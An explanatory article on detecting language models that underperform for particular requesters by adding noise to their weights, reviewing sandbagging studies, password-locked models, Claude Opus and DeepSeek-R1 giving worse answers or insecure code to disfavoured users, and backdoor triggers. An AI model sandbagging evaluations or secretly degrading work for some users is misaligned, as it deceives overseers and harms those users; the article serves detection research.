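# Adding noise to model weights when a language model works worse only for certain requesters

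## Underperforming for everyone and underperforming for some

A large language model can do good work for one requester and worse work for another on the same task. Suppose two organisations each ask a model to write the payment code for a website, and their requests are identical except for the organisation's name. The first gets sound code, while the second gets code that runs but contains a secret key in plain text and lets anyone open the administrator's page. Nobody at the second organisation has seen the better version, so they have little reason to suspect that it exists.

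Researchers have a test for hidden ability that might help here, although they built it for a different problem. They add small random numbers to the model's weights and run the model again. A model that does badly on purpose throughout an exam sometimes scores higher after this, even though random changes would normally make a program worse. This is probably because the noise disrupts whatever was keeping the score down before it ruins the underlying ability. Would the same treatment bring the second organisation's code up to the standard of the first's? And is a habit that affects only a few requesters easier or harder to break than one that affects everybody?

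### What counts as underperformance

The model's internal settings are its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model's output depends on those numbers, the text it is given and some randomness in how it chooses words. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Weight noise is a set of random numbers that a tester adds to chosen weights, one per weight, after all training is finished.

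Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word whether the developer or the AI system itself intends the poor performance. The paper also points out that developers have an obvious motive, because a model that scores low on a test of dangerous skills may escape restrictions on its release. The definition excludes accidents, but a model can do worse work for some people without anybody intending it, so "underperformance" is the safer word until someone has shown a purpose.

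To study sandbagging, experimenters need a model whose real ability they know. They can use a password-locked model, which they fine-tune to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They measure its full ability with the password, then check whether another method brings out that ability without the password.

A model may do badly on a whole evaluation no matter who asks, which is blanket underperformance. It may also do badly only on certain subjects. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model to fail questions about biological weapons without affecting its algebra. On a test that contains only weapons questions, this model looks the same as one that fails everything. In requester-conditional underperformance, the model does badly only when the request appears to come from, or to serve, a particular person, group or organisation. The people who get normal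 work are the favoured requesters, those who get worse work are the disfavoured requesters, and the difference between their scores on the same tasks is the requester gap.

Password-locked models are an imperfect stand-in for requester-conditional ones. In both, a cue in the prompt determines how good the work is, but the defaults are opposite. A password-locked model performs badly unless the prompt contains the password, whereas the model in the payments example performs well except for a few requesters. An evaluator who doesn't know the password therefore gets a low score, which noise might raise. An evaluator who sends ordinary prompts to the requester-conditional model gets ordinary scores, adds noise, sees the scores fall as they would in any healthy model, and concludes that nothing is wrong. To detect the underperformance, the evaluator must send the tasks under a disfavoured name,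 which requires already suspecting the right one.

### Where a requester gap comes from

A gap in performance between requesters can come from an instruction in the prompt. Companies that build products on a language model usually put a fixed block of text, the system prompt, before the user's message. That text could include an instruction to do careless work for a named rival. The weights would then contain nothing specific to the rival, and deleting the instruction would restore normal work.

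A developer could also fine-tune the model on good answers for most names and poor answers for a few. The model would learn to respond to the names themselves, so reading the system prompt would not reveal the gap.

The gap may instead be an association that the model picked up from its training data without anyone intending it. A model learns to continue a text the way similar texts usually continue. If most of the code it saw in connection with some region was amateurish, mentioning that region makes amateurish code more likely. Similarly, a question in simple or broken English may lead the model to give the kind of answer that tends to follow such English on the internet.

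These causes differ in whether the model has an intact ability to restore. With an instruction, the ability is intact almost by definition. With a trained response, it very probably is, because the same weights do the same task properly for everybody else. With an inherited association, the ability is intact if the model does the identical task well once the name is removed. But some gaps exist because the model never learned enough, and noise cannot restore an ability that training did not produce. A model that has read little in a language will write poorly in it, and one that has read little about a region's tax rules will get them wrong for clients in that region.

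Even when the model has the ability, noise may be less likely to help if the gap comes from an inherited association. The same general tendency to fit answers to their context could produce both the good work and the poor work, with no added mechanism for noise to disrupt. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to ask what caused a gap before expecting noise to close it.

### Users with less education or weaker English

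Some models work worse for certain requesters even though nobody is known to have rigged them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions to test whether the answers changed. They used 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and a control condition had no biography. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long since superseded, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

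One part of the study isolates education better than the rest. The experimenters wrote two pairs of biographies, one for an American and one for an Iranian. The biographies in each pair had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, so only the schooling differed. Each model answered the following percentages of SciQ questions correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
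|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude Opus shows a requester gap of 25.5 points between the more and less educated Iranian users, but only 2.4 points between the two Americans. So low education and Iranian origin each had little effect alone, but together they lowered the score a lot. GPT-4 shows almost no gap here, although its SciQ score fell by a statistically significant two to three points with another set of less educated biographies.

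Llama 3's results are harder to interpret because every biography lowered its score by more than ten points, including the well-educated American's. It scored even lower for that user than for the less educated American. Most of the drop from each biography seems to come from having any biography in the prompt. Comparing a disfavoured user with the no-biography control would count the whole drop as discrimination, so measuring a requester gap requires comparing one requester with another.

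Claude Opus often still had the knowledge it failed to give. Part of its loss came from refusals, which the scoring treats separately from wrong answers but which still lower the share of correct ones. Across both question sets, it declined to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.61% of the time in the control condition. It would not tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, but it answered correctly when the question came without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of the responses they annotated for less educated users. Some of it imitated rustic dialect, which does look like a model matching its context.

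They suggest two causes, neither of them deliberate. Training data may reflect native English speakers' prejudice against non-native speakers. And when human raters score answers during training, those who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. The study tests neither idea. They also concede that a language model wrote many of the biographies, and that these come close to caricature. Real users seldom introduce themselves with such biographies.

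A later study with milder cues found smaller differences. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used TruthfulQA, though not to replicate the earlier work. They told Llama 3.3 70B in one short sentence who the user was, using 18 identities based on education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Accuracy differed between identities by at most 3.8%. Factual accuracy varied most across education levels, which is consistent with the earlier finding. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the test. On a hard general-knowledge benchmark, identities' scores differed from the mean by an average of about 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B and about half a point or less for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B.

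Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether Llama was processing a true or a false answer. The probe was right 86–87% of the time whichever identity the prompt gave. Relative to their averages, the generated answers varied more than three times as much across identities as the probe's accuracy did. The identity cue seems to change what the model writes while preserving the information that separates true from false. This is decent evidence that an unintended performance gap can leave the underlying ability intact, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not that randomly disturbing the weights would lead the model to use it.

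### DeepSeek's code for groups that Beijing disfavours

The closest real case to the payments example involves DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That September, the Washington Post reported on tests by the American security firm CrowdStrike in which the model wrote less secure code for groups that the Chinese government disfavours. CrowdStrike published its own account in November, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

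CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. The system prompt always began by calling the model a helpful assistant that generates code. It could then add a phrase about the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company", a phrase about place or politics, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", or both. None of these phrases was relevant to the task. The testers sent every task five times under each of the 121 combinations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the downloaded weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could interfere. A second language model graded the code for vulnerabilities on a scale from 1 to 5. A human graded 85 of the responses to check this judge, which was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

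DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but on the published figures it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. In one example, the model wrote a secure, production-ready program for handling PayPal transactions. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the program had secret values written into it and was not valid code in its language, though the accompanying text described it as following PayPal's best practices.

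The 27.2% figure is weak evidence on its own because it comes from one of 121 combinations of phrases. Each combination was tested with fifty tasks sent five times, giving 250 responses. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, and if all responses are treated as independent (five answers to one task are not quite that), the rise is a little over two standard errors, which would be respectable only for a single comparison planned in advance. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. A figure pooled over every Tibet prompt would rest on far more responses, but the post doesn't give one. Uren (2025) made the same complaint in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, arguing that with a rate for only one very specific scenario, readers may be looking at the most striking result rather than a typical one.

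The choice of baseline also matters. According to the Washington Post extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, requests for industrial control systems were the riskiest kind, with flaws in 22.8% of answers. If that figure comes from the same data, which neither source confirms, about half of the rise for Tibet comes from the request being for an industrial control system, and the remaining 4.4 points could easily be chance.

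The Post's figure of 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State is much harder to attribute to chance. But it is a poor example of a specifically Chinese aversion, because Western models would not help with Islamic State projects at all.

An independent attempt to reproduce the effect failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes work with Aditya Singh that compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control. They tried 20 tasks with five responses each, using first a judge that graded from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also tried 282 samples from a security benchmark that grades code by automatic analysis instead of a language model, and programming problems unrelated to security, to see whether the model got worse at coding in general. No test showed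 a noticeable difference. On one set of problems, the model did not refuse until the prompt mentioned a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This failure to replicate is only limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With a hundred responses per condition, an eight-point difference would be roughly one and a half standard errors, so the first test could easily have missed an effect of the size that CrowdStrike reported. The judge in that test also rated 85% of the control code vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to make the code worse. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the approach may be at fault, since CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and neither replicator had a background in security. Still, the larger benchmark showed no effect either. The gap in code quality remains plausible, but nobody outside CrowdStrike is known to have reproduced it.

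Experts consulted by the Post suggested three possible causes: deliberate sabotage under government direction, uneven training data from the regions concerned, and the model inferring by itself that a rebellious region should get flawed code. DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when Tom's Hardware reported the story in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suspects that training for political conformity taught the model negative associations with certain names, and that these affected its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to unrelated bad behaviour. The model may also have simply been distracted, since any odd, irrelevant detail may make a model less accurate. Publishing the rates for equally odd but politically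 neutral phrases could rule this out. Nobody has established intent, either here or in the case of the less educated users.

The best sign that DeepSeek-R1 still had the ability to do the work comes from its refusals. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In those cases, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, but its final reply was a one-line apology. Because the testers ran the bare weights, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusal must be in the weights. It is less clear whether the ability is also intact when the model writes insecure code, since a flawed program doesn't show whether the model could have written a better one.

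### Whether anyone has run the direct test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds weight noise to a model that works worse for certain requesters and then scores the favoured and disfavoured requesters separately. Tice and colleagues tested noise on models that were told in the prompt to get answers wrong, models that were password-locked, and models that were asked to do their best but came across a developer's note saying they would not be deployed if they did too well on a mathematics test. Noise raised scores in all three situations, but the experimenters did not vary who was asking. Any claim about how noise affects performance for disfavoured requesters is therefore an inference from these related cases.

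Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek-R1 and add noise to its weights, but outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4 or Claude Opus, whose weights are not public. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights, which needs much less hardware, and reports that it often showed even more extreme biases. The failed replication is a more serious difficulty than access to weights, because an experimenter would have to find a gap that appears consistently without noise before testing whether noise can close it.

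## How weight noise raises the scores of models that underperform throughout a test

Most of the evidence that weight noise can undo deliberate underperformance comes from Tice and colleagues, who released their paper in December 2024 and published the final version in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They expected increasing noise to first raise a sandbagging model's score and then lower it, because the noise may disrupt the suppression before it disrupts the ability. In an early workshop version, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues guessed that this might happen because underperforming strategically may be more complicated than simply answering, and therefore less stable.

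### The noise procedure

The tester first runs the unaltered model on a test and records its score, b. The tester then draws a random number for each parameter from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that parameter. The noised model has parameters θ + ε, where θ is the original parameters and ε is the random numbers. At σ = 0.001, about two-thirds of the parameters change by less than 0.001 in either direction, and about one in twenty changes by more than 0.002. The tester then runs the same test on the noised model.

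Nobody knows beforehand how much noise a given model needs. Too little has no effect, and too much turns the output into nonsense. Tice and colleagues therefore raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, which gives 100 levels above zero. They repeat the sweep for five noise draws, because two draws of the same size push the weights in different directions and can have very different effects. The tester has to run the whole test on each of the resulting 500 noised models.

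The improvement ratio summarizes the results as φ = m/b, where m is the best score under noise and b is the score without noise. Suppose a model gets 20 of 30 questions right without noise, and five noised versions get 19, 22, 30, 17 and 4. Then φ is 30/20, or 1.5. If a healthy model also gets 20 without noise, and its noised versions get 20, 21, 18, 11 and 3, φ is 21/20, or 1.05.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to score the answers, because somebody has to pick out the best noised model. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't require examples of good work, and it doesn't require a theory about how the model underperforms.

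### Results with instructions, passwords and incentives

In the simplest setting, the prompt tells the model to do badly. Tice and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The improvement ratio was 2.48 with the instruction to do badly and 1.05 with a normal prompt. The weights start out identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the instruction.

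Password-locked models are a harder case because their underperformance is in the weights. Without the password, noise produced a ratio of 5.0 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and 3.12 on WMDP. In the control, where the prompt included the password, noise brought no meaningful gain. If the noise had just made the models better at mathematics, it should have helped there too.

In the third setting, nobody told or trained the model to do badly. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, was free to do its best on the mathematics test but had seen the developer's note about not deploying a model that did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two versions with noise added to their weights solved all 30. This result is the most relevant to models that work worse for certain requesters without anyone having intended it, since those models also do worse because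 of something they read, without being ordered to.

Tice and colleagues also built a classifier that separates sandbagging models from honest ones by their response to noise, and it was right 96% of the time on the mix of models in their experiments. If an auditor checked 1,000 models, 20 of them sandbagging, and the classifier was wrong 4% of the time about either kind, it would flag about 19 of the 20 sandbagging models and about 39 of the 980 honest ones. About two out of three flagged models would therefore be honest.

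A single noise draw succeeded 82% of the time, and the results kept improving up to 100 draws. If every draw had an independent 82% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and further draws would add almost nothing. So for some models, most draws probably fail. The results may also have kept improving just because the best of 100 scores tends to be higher than the best of five.

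### Noise through low-rank adapters

Drawing a separate random number for every weight of a very large model, hundreds of times over, takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, testers have borrowed low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, from fine-tuning. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. An adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of r = 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. The tester fills A and B with Gaussian noise and leaves W itself unchanged.

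The standard deviation for A and B cannot be the same as for direct noise, because A and B affect the model only through their product. Tice and colleagues convert between the two with σ_LoRA = r^(1/4)·√σ_direct. For r = 16 and σ_direct = 0.001, this gives 2 × 0.0316, or about 0.063. They postulate the scaling behind this formula and support it with one empirical comparison.

With the published formula, the plain product BA has a larger variance than direct noise. Each entry of BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of two independent random numbers with variance σ_LoRA². Each term has variance σ_LoRA⁴, so the sum has variance r·σ_LoRA⁴ and standard deviation √r·σ_LoRA². Setting this equal to σ_direct gives σ_LoRA = r^(−1/4)·√σ_direct, but the exponent of r in the paper has the opposite sign. In the example, a match would need a σ_LoRA of about 0.016. The published formula gives four times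 that, which makes the standard deviation of BA's entries sixteen times that of direct noise. However, much adapter software multiplies BA by a constant divided by r. If that factor is exactly 1/r, the published formula does match the variances, so anyone repeating the work has to check which scaling the code uses.

Even at equal variance, direct noise alters W in every direction independently, whereas the low-rank noise BA can only change a layer's output by mixtures of the same 16 patterns. A failure with low-rank noise is therefore only weak evidence that direct noise would fail.

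### What a high ratio can hide

Dividing by the baseline makes ratios hard to compare. Mistral Large's ratio could not have exceeded 1.5, because it started at 66.6% and no score is above 100%. A model that starts at 2% gets the same ratio by reaching 3%. Tice and colleagues report a ratio of 10.3 for Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model. This implies that its baseline was below 10%, but it is weak evidence of how much ability came back, since a rise from 2% to 21% would be enough. The ratio of 5.0 on GSM8k could also be a rise from 4% to 20% or from 15% to 75%. Mistral Large's result doesn't have this problem because its gain in percentage points is large.

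Multiple-choice tests have a more serious problem. A model that knows the right answer and has instructions to be wrong can avoid it nearly every time, and so score well below the 25% that random guessing gets on a test with four options. Suppose such a model scores 5%, and noise makes a fraction q of its answers random. Its expected score is then 5(1 − q) + 25q. When half of the answers are random, the score is 15% and φ is 3; when all of them are, the score is 25% and φ is 5. None of the model's ability has returned, and yet the ratio looks like a success. (A score far below chance is itself a sign of hidden knowledge, so a tester who saw 5% would hardly need noise to become suspicious.)

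Mistral-7B's ratio of 2.48 on WMDP could reflect scrambling if its score rose from 10% to 25%, or real recovery if it rose from 22% to 55%, so we need the scores to know which occurred. The password-locked model's ratio of 3.12 on WMDP is harder to interpret without knowing what the lock taught the model to do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes locks that make a model imitate a much weaker one. A weak model guesses instead of avoiding the right answer, so this kind of lock should leave the score near 25%, where scrambling cannot raise it, and a ratio of 3.12 would mean a peak of 78%. But if the lock had pushed the score down to 8%, scrambling alone could produce the same ratio. Scrambling does not explain the GSM8k result, because the model must work out numerical answers and a random number is almost never right. It also does not explain Mistral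 Large's result, because that model started far above the level of guessing and reached a perfect score.

The best of many scores is also partly due to luck. If a healthy model gets 60 out of 100 questions right on average, chance gives its score a standard deviation of about five points. The best of 500 independent attempts will typically be about three standard deviations above the average, near 75, for a ratio of 1.25. With 1,000 questions, the ratio is about 1.08. The scores of real noised models are not independent, so the effect will usually be smaller, but a ratio slightly above 1 still means little unless the tester corrects for the number of attempts. Luck would not produce a ratio of 2.48 on a test with several hundred questions.

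With only 30 problems, luck is harder to rule out. If Mistral Large's true success rate was two-thirds, a noised version that was no better had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of solving all 30. But its 20 correct answers could also come from a model whose true rate is 80%, although such a model would get 20 or fewer right only about 6% of the time. A model with that rate solves all 30 about once in 800 attempts, so a few hundred noised versions would have a fair chance of including one perfect score. Two perfect scores would be less likely, and problems of unequal difficulty would make perfect scores rarer still. The improvement is therefore probably real, but 30 problems are too few to say how large it is.

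### Honest models that improve under noise

Many honest models do not get worse when noise is added, although the method assumes they do. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.005, which is within the range that Tice and colleagues tested. They tried 500 random draws of noise on each model. On GSM8k, the share of noised models that matched or beat the original was 0% for the smallest model and 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola conclude that a large model's weights are surrounded by slightly different versions that are better at particular tasks and usually somewhat worse at others.

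Gan and Isola used this to improve models deliberately. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 noised copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 training questions, and has those 50 vote on each new question. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. The improvement ratio would be 5.9, higher than the password-locked models reached, although nobody had told Llama to fail. The comparison is not quite fair because part of the gain came from voting. The unaltered Llama scored 25.6% when it voted over its own repeated answers. Gan and Isola also found a substantial gain from the single best noised copy of one small model, without voting.

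Gan and Isola think these models were not sandbagging all along. Their best evidence is OLMo-3, whose developers publish its training data and methods so that others can check for intentional sandbagging. The score of its seven-billion-weight base version still rose from 31.3% to 59.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gan and Isola also argue that if a model knew the right answers but sometimes gave wrong ones, voting over its ordinary answers should recover most of the loss, and RandOpt usually does better than that. This argument is weaker because voting would also pick the wrong answer if a model sandbagged consistently.

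Some of the improvement is only in formatting, because a strict checker marks a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in the wrong place. When Gan and Isola examined a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on GSM8k, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted badly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The formatting gain is ordinary under-elicitation, so a higher score under noise can show that the original score was too low without showing that the model was holding back.

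*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) casts doubt on whether the honest models' gains depend on changing their weights. On Countdown, the instruction-tuned OLMo-3 with seven billion weights scored 66.6% normally and 90.8% with noise, selection and voting. Adding noise to a single block of layers produced much of this gain. Adding noise only to the final scores from which the model chooses its next word, with the weights unchanged, did at least as well as full weight noise on every task compared. If the same comparison on a sandbagging model showed that output noise raised its score as much as weight noise, there would be little reason to believe that weight noise had broken an internal mechanism.

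The best comparisons by Tice and colleagues still hold, because they tested the same model with and without the instruction or password and found large gains only when it was underperforming. But the points above undermine their claim that the response to noise is a reliable signal for any model. An auditor with a single suspicious model usually has no honest version to compare it with. If the model underperforms only for certain requesters, though, the auditor can use the favoured requester's scores under the same noise as the control.

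### Repetitions on other models

A small independent replication also found the main effect. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety, that used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 350 questions from GSM8k. The prompt told the model to be much less capable at mathematics than normal. The experimenter tried ten noise draws at five levels each, changing the size of the noise within a draw but not its direction. Accuracy recovered with some draws and not with others. In some cases, a little noise made the sandbagging model even worse and more of the same noise made it better, so a tester who stopped at the first drop in the score would have missed the recovery.

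In this project, the model most often underperformed by skipping its working and just stating a number. Across the noised versions, accuracy was closely tied to how often the model did this, so noise seems to have raised the score largely by getting the model to write out its reasoning again. The recovery was real, since random noise can't supply the ability to solve word problems, but it was fairly shallow, because anybody reading the answers could see that the working was missing. The model sometimes underperformed more subtly. In a problem about a monster that eats a ship every hundred years, it did an otherwise sensible calculation but had the monster eat one every year. The results don't show that noise repairs mistakes of this kind, which are closer to a hidden flaw in a disfavoured client's code.

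Noise also helped less with longer answers in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, which added it to a model's activations (the temporary values it computes while processing a text) instead of its weights. The prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer like a toddler who can't count. Noise clearly helped when the model had to answer at once, but only moderately when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the model often didn't follow the instruction even without noise, so there was less lost performance to recover.

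The same post then describes a test of a password-locked model on 32 mathematics problems that needed written reasoning. Noise did not improve performance when the model always chose its most likely next word, though the best of 100 noise vectors improved it slightly when the model chose words with some randomness. Using the noise to find good answers for further training never really helped. These results come from a different kind of noise and few problems, so they don't contradict the weight-noise results on GSM8k, but they are a reason not to expect noise to unlock every password-locked model.

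Later researchers have had mixed success with weight noise. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models instructed to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2, but the effect was much weaker and less reliable in models trained to sandbag. Weight noise has still become a standard point of comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a new method with several existing ones, including weight noise.

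### Why damage might restore ability

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what the noise might be disrupting, although it does not test noise. The researchers used four methods to make three models with seven to eight billion weights sandbag on multiple-choice science questions: a prompt, fine-tuning on a password, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and circuit breaking (retraining that pushes a model's internal states away from their original values).

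A language model processes text in layers, about thirty of them in these models. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. Tan and colleagues recorded this list for 40 questions, once with the model answering honestly and once with it sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they call the sandbagging axis. They then ran the model in its sandbagging condition and, at one layer, reset its position along this axis to the honest value, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

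R = (accuracy after the reset − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

R is 0 if the reset did nothing and 1 if it closed the whole gap. The reset restored the ability in 28 of the 33 runs that used prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the median recovery was 96%. It worked only at certain depths, because later layers could trigger sandbagging again if the reset came too early, and the answer was already determined if it came too late.

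So in these models, the decision to underperform depends largely on one number at each layer, the position along a single axis, while the knowledge needed for the answer is in thousands of other numbers. This would fit the noise results fairly well, since a random change to the weights can shift that one number far enough to make the model answer honestly without destroying its ability to answer. The change can just as easily shift the number the other way, which may be why only some random draws of noise raise the score. But this explanation is inferred from a much more precise intervention. Random noise isn't aimed at the axis, and only a small part of it falls along any one direction.

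The circuit-broken models, by contrast, rewrote their whole internal state over a band of layers when the password was missing. Resetting a single layer failed wherever Tan and colleagues tried it, but replaying the internal values stored from runs with the password at every layer restored full performance, so the models still had the ability. If a precise change at one layer can't restore performance, random noise seems unlikely to do much better.

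## Whether a narrow condition makes underperformance easier or harder to break

The models in these experiments underperformed on a whole test, or at least on every question that came without a password. A model that does worse work only for certain requesters first has to recognise who is asking. Noise could disrupt that recognition as well as the underperformance itself, which might make the behaviour more fragile. But a developer who wants a model to treat one name differently from all others has to train it to do so, and that training may make the behaviour hard to remove.

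### Recognition, gate and routine

A model that underperforms only for certain requesters needs three parts. The first identifies the requester, for example from a company's name in the prompt. The second, the gate, uses that identification to select either normal or worse work. The third produces the worse work, for example by leaving out a security check while keeping the code plausible. Real networks may not divide this neatly, but the division is useful because damage to each part would change the model's output in a different way.

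Suppose the payments model scores 80 on a coding test for the favoured organisation and 50 for the disfavoured one. These invented scores show what a tester might see under noise:

| What the noise does | Favoured score | Disfavoured score | Requester gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Breaks recognition, or switches the gate off | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Makes the gate fire on everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
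| Damages the routine | 80 | anywhere from 0 to 80 | 0 to 80 |
| Destroys the ability | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The gap is zero in three of the five rows, but the disfavoured organisation gets better work in only one of those three. A tester who reported only the gap would record a complete success even if the gate fired for everyone and all requesters got worse work.

Noise can improve the model's work for the targeted client either by stopping the model from recognising the client or by disabling the gate that makes it work worse when it does. Both give the same scores, but the tester could tell them apart by asking the noised model who the client is. If it answers correctly and still writes good code, the noise has probably disabled the gate. Noise can also blur recognition without removing it, and the model may then start doing worse work for an organisation with a similar name.

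The effects of noise are hardest to predict when it damages the routine that produces the underperformance. The routine still runs, but badly, so the model's code might crash instead of hiding a flaw, or the flaw might never get into the code.

Work on refusal shows that a conditional behaviour can fail in two ways. A chat model normally helps with most requests and refuses harmful ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier research that found a direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

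### The gate's margin

A simple model shows what determines whether noise switches a gate off. It is only an illustration, and no real network is known to work exactly like this. Suppose the gate computes one number from the prompt, and the model does worse work whenever this number is above zero. For the disfavoured requester, the number is m, which is the margin. Each noise draw shifts the number by a random amount from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The gate switches off if the shift takes the number below zero, which has probability

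P(off) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n draws switches the gate off is 1 − (1 − P(off))ⁿ.

| Margin | One draw | At least one of 5 draws | At least one of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = s | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| m = 2s | 2.3% | 11% | 90% |
| m = 3s | 0.13% | 0.7% | 13% |

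The formula does not depend on how many requesters the behaviour affects. A narrow condition does add the recognition step, and noise could break that step instead of the gate. If recognition failed as easily as the gate and independently of it, the chance per draw at m = s would rise from 16% to 29%. The extra step therefore at most doubles the chance here, whereas doubling the margin would cut it about sevenfold, from 16% to 2.3%, so the margin matters much more than the narrowness.

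Larger noise makes s larger, so a tester can overcome a larger margin by adding more noise, but only until the noise destroys the model's ability. A draw will therefore switch the gate off often only if the margin m is small compared with s at the largest noise the ability can survive. Suppose s grows in proportion to σ and equals m at σ = 0.003, but the model stops writing working code above σ = 0.002. At σ = 0.002, m is 1.5 times s, and a draw switches the gate off only 6.7% of the time.

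That limit depends on the task. If noise gives each line of a program a 1% chance of being wrong, a one-line answer is almost unaffected, but only 13% of 200-line programs will have no errors. Noise that is harmless on a multiple-choice test may therefore be too much for the work the disfavoured organisation asked for.

Suppose the model underperforms when an internal number, which depends on the requester, is above zero. If a draw of noise shifts that number by the same amount for everyone, a downward shift can restore good work for a disfavoured requester, and an upward shift can spoil it for a favoured one. These outcomes are equally likely if both requesters' numbers are equally far from zero. In a model that underperforms for everybody, an upward shift has no effect a tester can see, because everyone already gets bad work.

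The margin probably also varies between prompts. A name in the first line may produce a stronger response than one deep in a long document, so a single draw of noise could restore performance on some tasks but not others.

### Reasons to expect a fragile gate or a robust one

A narrow condition may make underperformance easier to break, partly because it adds complexity. Tice and colleagues guess that deliberate underperformance is unstable because it is complex. If so, underperformance that also depends on who is asking should be even less stable.

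The behaviour may also depend on little training and a small change to the weights. A developer might include 100 examples for the disfavoured name in a training set of 10,000. Security researchers study similar behaviours called backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular cue, or trigger. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports working backdoors that took up 0.02% to 0.11% of a model's weights.

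*SilentCall* (2026) reports that how well a model learns a trigger depends on the number of examples, not their share of the training data. A model could therefore learn a rare name thoroughly.

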